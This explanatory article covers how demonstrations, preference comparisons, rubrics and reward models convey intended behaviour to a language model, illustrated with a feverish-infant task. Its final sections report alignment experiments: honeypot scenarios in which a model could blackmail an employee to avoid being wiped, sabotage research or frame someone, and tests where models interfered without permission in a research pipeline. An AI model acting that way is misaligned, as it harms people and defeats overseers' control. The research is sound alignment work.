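# What rubrics, demonstrations, preference comparisons and reward models tell a learner about intended behaviour

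## The four formats, with one task written in each

Developers first train a large language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This teaches it a great deal but does not yet make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Getting it to answer takes a second round of training, called post-training, for which people must supply some record of how they want the model to behave.

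Developers commonly use four formats to try to convey intended behaviour to a learner. Intended behaviour is what the people specifying the task want the system to do, including in situations they never wrote down. The learner is the model in training, together with its training method and whatever it learned earlier. A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer to imitate. A comparison is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for checking an answer. A reward model is a trained network that gives any answer a single score, and developers usually fit it to a large collection of comparisons.

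A learner has to generalise from a finite record to every situation, and most of the trouble comes from situations the record doesn't cover. Each format leaves different things unspecified, which is easiest to see when the same intention is written in all four.

### A baby with a fever

A parent writes to a medical assistant that their ten-week-old baby has a fever, and asks what to do. Suppose the people building the assistant want an answer that meets five requirements:

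1. It tells the parent first that a health professional must see the baby now.
2. It gives no medicine dose.
3. It is medically accurate.
4. It is short.
5. Its urgency rests on a reason, the infant's age, which does not carry over to an older child with a mild fever.

Official advice supports the urgency. In *High temperature (fever) in children*, Britain's public health service, the NHS, tells parents to phone its 111 line urgently if a child under three months has a temperature of 38°C or higher, or if they think the child does. It also says parents can usually look after a feverish child at home. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, places every infant under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more in its high-risk group, and recommends a face-to-face assessment within two hours when the first contact is remote. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics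 (2025), in *Fever and Your Baby*, asks parents to call the pediatrician immediately about a fever at that age, even if the baby shows no other sign of illness. For a child over six months, it sets the threshold for calling at 39.4°C.

The reason is the risk of a serious bacterial infection. *Prevalence of Invasive Bacterial Infection Among Febrile Infants* (Umana and Waterfield, 2025) analysed 1,821 feverish infants who came to hospitals in the UK and Ireland. Among those aged 61 to 90 days, the group that includes a ten-week-old, 2.7% had bacteria in the blood or in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The rate was 4.8% for infants who looked unwell on clinical assessment and 0.4% for those who looked well. A parent typing into a chat window cannot supply that assessment, so the argument has to rely on age.

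Requirement 2, by contrast, bans doses because the people specifying the task chose to. The NHS rules out ibuprofen under three months but paracetamol only under two months, and a ten-week-old is just past that, so even a learner with excellent medical knowledge would have to get the rule from the specification. The choice is defensible because NICE warns clinicians against using a fall in temperature after medicine to tell serious illness from mild, and a parent who sees the fever drop might put off the call.

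The five requirements also do not mention recent vaccination. *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*, from NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, makes an exception for fever within 48 hours of a vaccination, provided the baby has no other warning signs. Babies there get vaccinations from eight weeks, so the exception could easily apply at ten weeks. The specifiers presumably have a view on whether the assistant should ask about vaccination, and that view is part of the intended behaviour whether or not they recorded it.

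### The intention in each format

As a demonstration, the specifiers pair the parent's message with this answer:

> A doctor or nurse needs to see your baby now. Call 111 and say that your baby is ten weeks old and has a fever. In a baby under three months, a fever can mean a serious infection even without other signs of illness.

The answer meets all five requirements, and a learner who had only this text could pick up the tone, the order of the points and the number to call. The learner could not tell that stating a dose is forbidden, because the answer also leaves out thermometers, feeding and what to pack for the hospital, and the missing dose looks no different from those omissions. It also couldn't tell whether the answer's length, forty-five words, is a limit or a coincidence. The answer mentions the infant's age but doesn't show whether the parent of a three-year-old with a mild fever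 should get the same urgent reply.

For a comparison, the specifiers need a second answer. Suppose it says fever is common in babies, recommends plenty of feeds and a stated number of millilitres of infant paracetamol, suggests a doctor if the temperature has not fallen by tomorrow, and is ten words shorter than the first. An annotator marks the first answer as better, and that verdict is the only new information. The record now contains an example of what to avoid, which the demonstration lacked. But the losing answer has several faults, and the annotator could have been objecting to the delay, the dose or the missing reason. The verdict is even consistent with a preference for longer answers, the opposite of requirement 4. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise pairwise comparisons in general for collapsing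 all the criteria into one judgment, so that nobody can tell which aspects of an answer were right or wrong.

The comparison also leaves out how strong the preference was. Annotators sometimes record this on a scale, but as Lambert notes, the most common practice is to reduce their ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer. The result would be the same if both answers were poor and one was slightly less poor. The specifiers would also reject an answer that sends the baby to a doctor at once and then adds a dose, but their comparison gives no grounds for rejecting it because it didn't include such an answer.

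A reward model given the parent's message and the first answer returns a number, say 2.3 (all scores here are invented). On its own, this number means almost nothing. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter in the standard fitting method, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and 2.3 could belong to an excellent answer or a dreadful one. If the paracetamol answer scores −0.4, the usual formula converts the gap of 2.7 into a predicted chance of about 94% that a person would prefer the first answer. But you can't recover any of the five requirements from the two scores, or tell where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls or why the first answer scored higher.

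People wrote the demonstration and chose between the two answers, and people can write a rubric, but the reward model's score of 2.3 came from a trained network. Training adjusted the network until its scores agreed reasonably well with a body of human judgments, and its score for any new answer is an extrapolation from those judgments. This is convenient because the network can score answers that no person has looked at. But when an answer that gives a dose scores well, the fault may lie in the human judgments or in the fitting, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

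Last, the rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The first sentence tells the parent to have a health professional see the baby now | 5 |
| The answer gives no medicine dose | 5 |
| Every medical statement in the answer is accurate | 4 |
| The answer is no longer than 80 words | 2 |
| The answer gives the baby's age as the reason for urgency | 3 |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an organised set of independent criteria, stated in words and designed so that an evaluator can check each one separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, in which each criterion gets a yes or a no and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. The evaluator is usually a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion (or,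 in other set-ups, which of two answers is better).

The fever rubric is close to real ones. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, has emergency referrals among its seven themes, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its rubrics, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models. A rule like "no dose" doesn't suit every medical question, though. In a rubric Gunjal and colleagues print for a question about treating severe acidosis, a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate carries the highest weight.

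The rubric is the first of these formats to state the ban on doses, but it omits other things. The answer "See a doctor now, because your baby is only ten weeks old" passes all five lines, yet it leaves a frightened parent without a number to call or any idea what to say, both of which the demonstration supplied. The specifiers also had to replace "short" with a made-up figure of 80 words. The last line checks that the answer gives the baby's age as a reason, but not that the urgency would go away if the child were three years old, which a judge couldn't tell from this one answer anyway.

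The 5 beside the dose criterion is also ambiguous. It could mean that an answer must never give a dose, or that giving one loses five points, which a good answer can earn back elsewhere. Some rubric writers tag criteria to mark the difference. Lambert reproduces a ten-line rubric for a museum curator's request in which five lines are tagged "Hard Rule" (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and five "Principle" (engaging language, no needless detail). Whether the tags have any effect depends on how the judge or training code uses them.

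### Where each format enters training

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. The developers show the model a prompt with its demonstrated answer and adjust the model's parameters so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert describes this as the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, but on much more selective data. He adds that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so that the model learns to write answers rather than parents' questions. In the fever example, training makes the forty-five words above more likely, and makes other answers less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

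Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model produces itself. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. The policy generates some answers, something outside it assigns each a reward, and an update raises the probability of the answers that did well and lowers that of the others. In its basic form the update to the parameters $\theta$ is

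$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which that answer becomes more probable, and $\Psi$ is a number for how good the answer was, typically relative to the average. A positive $\Psi$ moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before this stage. No ideal answer need appear anywhere in the process. If the policy never happens to produce a reply that sends the baby to a doctor, the reward can only sort the inadequate replies among themselves.

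Demonstrations are used in supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons are mostly used to fit a reward model, which then supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. A rubric can also be used to produce the reward, with a judge grading answers against it. For example, Gunjal and colleagues had their policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, write sixteen answers to every prompt, and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them using the rubric for that prompt.

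Training for a single system often uses several formats in turn. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT set the pattern for the field. By Lambert's account, its training used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The comparisons could settle questions the demonstrations left open, and the reward model then replaced the annotators in scoring outputs during reinforcement learning.

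### Six kinds of information

Six kinds of gap in the fever example are worth tracking, and they also appear in non-medical tasks.

1. What is forbidden or required. The dose belongs here, and so does sending the baby to a professional at once. Such a requirement is a constraint: no other merit of an answer makes up for breaking it.
2. What is better. Of two answers that are otherwise equal, the specifiers want the shorter.
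3. By how much. They would put up with an extra forty words to avoid a medical error, and perhaps with ten for a kinder tone.
4. Why. The baby's age makes a serious infection likelier.
5. In which situations. The urgency covers a ten-week-old who seems perfectly well and does not cover a three-year-old with a mild fever. The baby who had a vaccination yesterday is still undecided.
6. How to carry it out. This is the actual wording, with the number to call and what to say on the phone.

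These overlap, especially the fourth and fifth. Someone who knows that age is the reason can work out that the three-year-old may stay at home, and can make a fair guess about a baby of fourteen weeks. Inferring the reason from the two cases is harder, because someone told "urgent at ten weeks, not urgent at three years" could just as well conclude that it depends on whether the child can walk.

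## How to tell whether a format carries enough information

A gap in the record does harm only if it changes what the learner does. The fever comparison leaves open whether the annotator objected to the dose or the delay, but this doesn't matter if the learner would behave identically either way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They worked out what an unlimited supply of each common kind of training data would establish about a person's intention.

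We can represent the intention as a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to whatever the system might do. A data source is then a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward function would supply. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the learner observes $f(R^*)$, and the best it can do is find some $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$. Each data source therefore divides all possible reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data, and collecting more data of the same kind never separates the members of a group. The group that contains $R^*$ is the ambiguity of the data.

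A use of the reward is a function too, $g$, whose output might be a trained policy or just a verdict on two new answers. The data source suffices for the use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \qquad \text{for all } R_1, R_2,$$

that is, if every reward function in a group leads to the same result. Suppose the specifiers could have had only two intentions, one that penalises doses and one that penalises delay. Both produce the same verdict on the two fever answers, so they share a group. The comparison suffices if the learner will only ever choose between those two answers. It doesn't suffice if the learner might also send the baby to a doctor at once and add a dose, because one intention penalises the dose and the other is indifferent to it.

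Skalse and colleagues write the condition as $f \le g$ and read it as "$f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$". The same relation can compare two formats. If $g$ is a second data source instead of a use, $f \le g$ means that $f$ determines everything that $g$ determines. Two sources can also be incomparable, which means that each determines something the other does not.

### Why conversion cannot restore what a format dropped

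If you can compute $g$ from $f$, so that $g(R) = h(f(R))$ for some function $h$, then $f \le g$. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then applying $h$ to both sides gives $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Anything you compute from an object therefore has all of that object's ambiguity and may have more.

The fever rubric loses information when its verdicts are reduced to a total. Its weights sum to 19. An answer that breaks only the ban on doses earns 14, and so does an answer that runs too long and never mentions the baby's age. Their lists of verdicts differ, but nothing computed from the total alone can distinguish them.

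When a conversion seems to add information that the source lacks, the addition comes from the converter's own assumptions. A language model that turns comparisons into criteria might look at the fever pair and correctly write "gives no medicine dose". But it would have written the same line if the annotator had objected only to the delay, since the comparison would have been the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that no fixed rule for picking one of the compatible reward functions makes an insufficient source sufficient. The rule picks the same $R'$ for the whole group, so if the members require different results, it must be wrong for some of them. The learner's prior can help by excluding some reward functions in advance, provided the true one isn't among them.

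### What unlimited data would settle

The theorems concern a system that moves through a finite set of states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, sometimes by chance, and earns the reward $R(s,a,s')$. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below one, and the sum of these discounted rewards is the return $G$. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. $A_*(s,a)$ measures how far action $a$ falls short of the best action in $s$. $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

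| Data | How the data depend on the reward | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | The person takes exactly the actions with $A_*(s,a) = 0$ | Any $R'$ with the same best actions in every state |
| Noisily rational behaviour | $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{k A_*(s,a)}$ | $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ that is zero where the process ends; also any change that keeps the expected reward of each action |
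| Noisy comparisons of fragments | $P(\zeta_2 \text{ beats } \zeta_1) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-k(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1))}}$ | Nothing, apart from rewards for impossible events |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | $\zeta_2$ ranks at least as high as $\zeta_1$ exactly when $G(\zeta_2) \ge G(\zeta_1)$ | Always the scale, $R' = cR$ with $c > 0$; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
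| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The person prefers the higher expected return | The unit and the zero point of the return, $G' = cG + d$ with $c > 0$ |

The change involving $\Phi$, known as potential shaping, adds reward when the system enters a state and subtracts it when the system leaves. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except a term for the starting state, so no decision changes. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories also leave an additive constant undetermined. Comparisons of fragments avoid this because a fragment can be empty, and its return of exactly zero is a fixed point for measuring the others.

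Demonstrations of optimal behaviour leave the most undetermined, because they show which action is best but not how the others rank. This is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, but Skalse and Abate prove that it isn't enough to rank the other policies in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions. The ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, so the training signal has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones.

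### Order and size

It seems odd that a noisy annotator should be more informative than a perfect one. The reason is that, under the formula in the table, the annotator errs more often when two options are close, so the error rate measures the distance between them. If $p$ is the share of votes for the second option, then

$$G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1) = \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $k = 1$, a gap of 2.7 between the reward model's scores gives a 94% chance of preference, and the same calculation run backwards recovers the gap from that percentage. But a perfect annotator would choose the better answer every time, whether the gap was 2.7 or 0.01, so the verdicts would show the order of the options (ordinal information) but not the sizes of the gaps (cardinal information).

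Noise in the comparisons can be used to measure the gap between two options only if annotators make fewer errors as the gap grows. If an annotator gets one comparison in ten wrong however close the options are, the errors carry no information about the gap's size. Measuring the gap also takes a lot of votes. If 94 of 100 annotators prefer the first fever answer, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.9 to 3.6. If all 100 prefer it, a gap of 6 fits the votes nearly as well as a gap of 60. Noise is therefore least useful for measuring very large gaps, which is a problem for learning constraints, because a constraint is supposed to be a very large gap.

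When outcomes depend on chance, a learner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to one person and 10, 1 and 0 to another. Both people rank the outcomes identically, so noiseless comparisons of the three can't tell these people apart. A choice between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst would separate them. The coin flip is worth 5 on average, so the first person takes the middle outcome and the second takes the coin flip. The first person is indifferent when the gamble has a 90% chance of the best outcome, and the second when it has a 10% chance.

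The fever task has the same structure. The best outcome is a healthy baby who stays at home, the middle one is a trip to the doctor, and the worst is an untreated serious infection. Hardly anyone would dispute that order. Umana and Waterfield found an infection rate of 2.7% at this age. If we assume, crudely, that waiting leaves every infection untreated and a trip leaves none, then telling the parent to wait is worth 9.73 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 10 (the best). Urgent advice is right only if a trip to the doctor is worth more than that, and a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show how much a trip is worth.

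For language models, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred of the models it could produce. These comparisons don't show how much each prompt matters relative to the others. Suppose one model is better on the fever question and another is better on a cover letter. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their verdicts are identical whether the fever question matters a thousand times more than the cover letter or a thousand times less. Training still trades one prompt against another, and in the paper's experiments, ordinary preference training made performance steadily worse on some samples. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to show a related result: training on ordinal preferences can leave a model significantly worse than the best achievable, even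 with unlimited, noiseless data collected from annotators during training.

Both theorems are consistent with the one on noisy comparisons, because they concern verdicts without informative noise. Whether real noise supplies the missing information depends on whether annotators hesitate less when the difference between two answers matters more, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. They might agree almost unanimously about two cover letters but split over two answers about a fever, where far more is at stake. Some apparent noise also comes from annotators wanting different things.

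### One prompt, one answer

A language model that answers a single prompt is a much simpler system than the theorems allow for. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and there are no later steps. In this case, demonstrations and comparisons carry the same information in principle, as an identity in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows.

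Training with a reward $r(x,y)$ and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ means choosing $\pi$, for each prompt $x$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. Define a new policy by reweighting the starting one,

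$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is greatest when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the trained policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

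$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Anyone who knows the starting policy, the penalty strength and the trained policy's full distribution can therefore calculate the reward, except for the last term, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Suppose the only possible replies to the parent are the two fever answers, with rewards 2.3 and −0.4. The starting policy gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, and $\beta = 1$. Training changes these probabilities to 78.8% and 21.2%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.37 and −1.33. Each is 0.93 below the true reward, which is $\log Z$, so the difference between them is still 2.7.

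The same conclusion holds for noisy comparisons, since they too depend only on differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same comparisons and the same trained policy. This allows direct preference optimisation to skip the separate reward model and use the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the starting policy, in its place.

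The lost constant is therefore harmless for this kind of training. But someone who wants to know whether the best available answer is good enough to send to a parent, or which prompts the model handles worst, needs that constant, and neither comparisons nor the policy's distribution provides it.

Training may also need much less than the full reward. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same reweighting formula and assumes that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an imperfect reward shuffles the scores. It calculates that a reward which ranks the top 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest comes close to the best achievable win rate once the policy has drifted moderately far. A reward that ranks the top answers in reverse may look acceptable early on, but the win rate then collapses. Both results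 arise because the exponential in the formula concentrates the trained policy on high-scoring answers. But win rate is an average, so a policy could do well on it while occasionally giving a dose.

The equivalence between the two formats also requires demonstrations that give the whole distribution over answers, from a source whose starting policy and penalty strength the learner knows. Human writers have neither. If they write the best answer they can, their demonstrations belong in the table's first row and reveal only what is best. Nobody collects the whole distribution, either. The specifiers wrote one forty-five-word reply out of countless possible ones. A single comparison carries even less information, at most one bit. So the practical differences between the two formats come from how much data people can collect, what errors they make when writing or judging, and what the learner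 assumes about whatever the data don't cover.

### Combining formats and changing the situation

If two data sources are incomparable, each shows some change to the reward function that the other doesn't, so using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays fixed, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. In the fever task, a few comparisons about three-year-olds might do much more to show that age is the reason than a hundred more about ten-week-olds.

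Changing the environment after training is riskier. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance, and a person's behaviour shows only that the action is worth 5 on average. A and B could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or −520 and 530. If the chance of A rises to 60%, the last pair gives an average of −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances change at all, for any value you choose, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and assigns the action that value in the new environment. The result covers every source that reveals only the expected value of actions, including all the behaviour in the table. Skalse and Abate prove a similar failure when the discount rate changes.

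The theorem gives extreme results only when the rewards are extreme. If A and B must both lie between 0 and 10, the new average can only fall between 4 and 6. The problem also disappears if the reward depends on the state and the action alone, or if annotators compare the outcomes directly. A version of it still applies to assistants. Judgments of answers to British parents could reflect either a preference for the words "Call 111" or a preference for getting the baby to a clinician. An answer with those words satisfies both preferences in Britain, but only the first in the United States, where 111 is not a health line.

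### When the model of the person is wrong

Every row of the table assumes that the learner knows how people turn their intentions into data. Skalse and Abate studied what happens when this assumption is false in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

Assuming perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error, while the noisily rational model tolerates some, depending on the goal. If the goal is only to find the best policy, the model tolerates anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. If the goal is to rank all policies correctly, it tolerates only a wrong value of $k$, which stretches or shrinks the inferred reward. The same applies to comparisons, where a developer who overestimates how reliable the annotators are will underestimate the gaps in reward but still get the order right. Rescaling the reward cannot, however,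 remove the effect of a systematic preference for longer answers.

Errors about the person's discount rate, or about how they believe the world responds to their actions, are the most damaging. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that an arbitrarily small error of either kind can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which they call very large. They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and they suggest it would be reasonable to exclude such people.

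These are worst-case theorems about small formal environments with unlimited data, and they don't predict how often a particular developer will go wrong. They also assume that a reward function can express the intention, but Skalse and Abate note that this is false for some natural preferences.

Rubrics fall almost entirely outside the framework. The test needs a function from intentions to data. Comparisons and behaviour have standard, if debatable, formulas for this, but it is hard to see what the formula for a rubric would be. Two people who want exactly the same thing from a medical assistant might write five lines or fifty, and the ban on doses appears only if somebody thought of it. The inheritance result still applies to any score computed from a finished rubric, but how much the rubric itself leaves open depends on who wrote it and how the judge reads it.

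## Demonstrations: what an example shows and what it leaves unsaid

In the theorems above, a demonstration is a single choice of action, which shows only which action is best. But a written answer is also a string of tokens, and supervised fine-tuning trains on every one of them, so a learner can pick up a lot from one good reply to a frightened parent. However, the training doesn't separate the parts of the reply that matter from the rest.

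### What the loss rewards, token by token

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the imitation loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so the logarithm splits into a sum. Averaged over the $T$ tokens of the answer, as in the per-token form in *RLP* (2025), it is

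$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the demonstrated text before it. Every position has the same weight.

For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token. In the first sentence of the fever answer, the word after "A doctor or nurse needs to see your baby" is "now". Later, the answer says that a fever "can" mean a serious infection, where "may" would have done just as well. If the model gives "now" and "can" a probability of 50% each, each word adds 0.69 to the sum. Raising either probability to 90% reduces the sum by 0.59. The loss therefore falls by the same amount whether the word gets the baby to a doctor tonight or is a matter of taste.

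The same goes for the words the answer doesn't use. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to an alternative token's score is that token's current probability, so training pushes each alternative down in proportion to how likely it was. If "today" and "tomorrow" each had a probability of 20%, training pushes them down equally, even though "tomorrow" would leave the baby at home overnight.

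Each term also conditions on the preceding demonstrated text, so the learner only practises the second sentence after the demonstrator's first. If it later opens a reply with "Fever is common in babies", no demonstration shows how to continue from there to recommending a doctor.

### What an example keeps

Even so, the demonstration conveys things that would be tedious or impossible to write down. It shows the tone, the order of the points, the number to call and how the requirements fit together. For example, "be brief" and "give the reason" conflict, and the answer resolves the conflict by giving the reason in one sentence.

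*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical experience with post-training, describes imitation as the way a model learns the form of a task. Its search agent needed a round of imitation before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade in reinforcement learning. The same account says that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge, and that the learner can at best become as good as the demonstrator. Developers can raise that limit somewhat by discarding the demonstrator's failures. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model write several solutions to each maths problem and kept only those with the right final answer, so their demonstrations were better than the demonstrator's average. This filtering relied on a judgment that the examples alone didn't contain.

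### Why a missing dose is not a ban

Suppose the specifiers write a thousand answers to parents of feverish babies, and none of them gives a dose. If these are a fair sample of how the specifiers write, the learner can be 95% confident that they include a dose less than about 0.3% of the time. But the answers would look the same if the specifiers had forbidden doses, if they had never thought about doses, or if they would give one to any parent who asked but no parent in the data did. A million such answers would lower the 0.3% bound but still not show which of these is true. At a rate of 0.3%, a learner that copies the frequency would give about three thousand doses in a million conversations.

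When a parent asks "How many millilitres of paracetamol can I give?" and the answer leaves out the dose, the omission is noticeable. One demonstration on this prompt is better evidence of a ban on stating doses than the thousand others, but it leaves the ban's scope open. The ban might cover all medicines or only paracetamol, and all children or only young babies. The learner fills in the rest from what it already expects, so identical demonstrations can lead different learners to different values.

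Priorities are just as hard to infer. The fever answer meets all five requirements, so a learner can't tell from it which one the specifiers would give up if they had to.

### *Teaching Claude Why*

The natural way to demonstrate a prohibition, then, is to collect prompts that tempt the assistant to break it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this on a large scale. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from choosing harmful actions when it works as an agent with tools. They tested it with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that the company is about to wipe the model and that the employee in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Two other tests offer the chance to sabotage research or frame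 someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and sampled the model's responses. They used a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's own reward model worked even less well, and the researchers think its scores were a poor measure of good conduct in such situations.

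They then sampled responses with extra instructions in the prompt and deleted the instructions before training. In the most effective version, they asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still resisted in every transcript, but it more often reasoned openly about its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. Some datasets differed in size, but repeating part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each gave similar results.

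The researchers' next dataset, "difficult advice", was less like the test because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to make approvals faster.

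| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None of the datasets below | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct with fuller ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

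The last row comes from removing one step of the process that produced the advice. Claude drafted the users' questions from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and then revised them. It then drafted an answer to each question and rewrote it using the relevant section. Skipping the revision of the questions raised the rate to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the rewrite of the answers removed nearly all of the benefit.

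The advice dataset also did best on the main measure of a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### Were the reasons responsible?

The advice result is hard to attribute to memorising the test, because the advice prompts look so different from it. The step from 15% to 3% is harder to interpret. In the example Kutasov and colleagues print from the weaker dataset, the assistant also gives a reason, refusing to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. So the two datasets differ in how much ethical reasoning they contain, and in much else. The extra instructions also encouraged transparency and deference to humans, and in the printed example from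 the stronger dataset the assistant documents the situation and looks for proper channels to raise its objection. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the stronger responses as rewritten to include deliberation about values. On either account, the researchers replaced whole responses rather than adding only a reason to a fixed response. The rewrite behind the 19% figure has the same problem, since it could have improved the advice as well as the explanation.

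Another possible explanation for the weak result is that the transcripts gave the model little to learn. All 10,000 were its own responses, so most of their text was already about as probable as training could make it. The only new information was which responses the filter had kept. If the model resisted in 78% of the training scenarios, perfectly learning to resist would reduce the summed loss by $-\log 0.78$, or about 0.25, over a transcript of some 3,000 tokens. That is less than half the reduction from becoming surer of the word "can" in the fever answer. The responses with fuller reasoning came from a model given special instructions. It would seldom have written them otherwise, so training on them could reduce the loss much more. The reasons may still have caused the stronger result, but other kinds of unfamiliar text might have had some of the same effect.

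The experiments come from one developer and mostly used small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but other tests have found other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional research pipeline whose purpose the model had previously objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5 of 20, though both told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these numbers aren't estimates of how often models would interfere in ordinary use.

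### Stated reasons in other experiments

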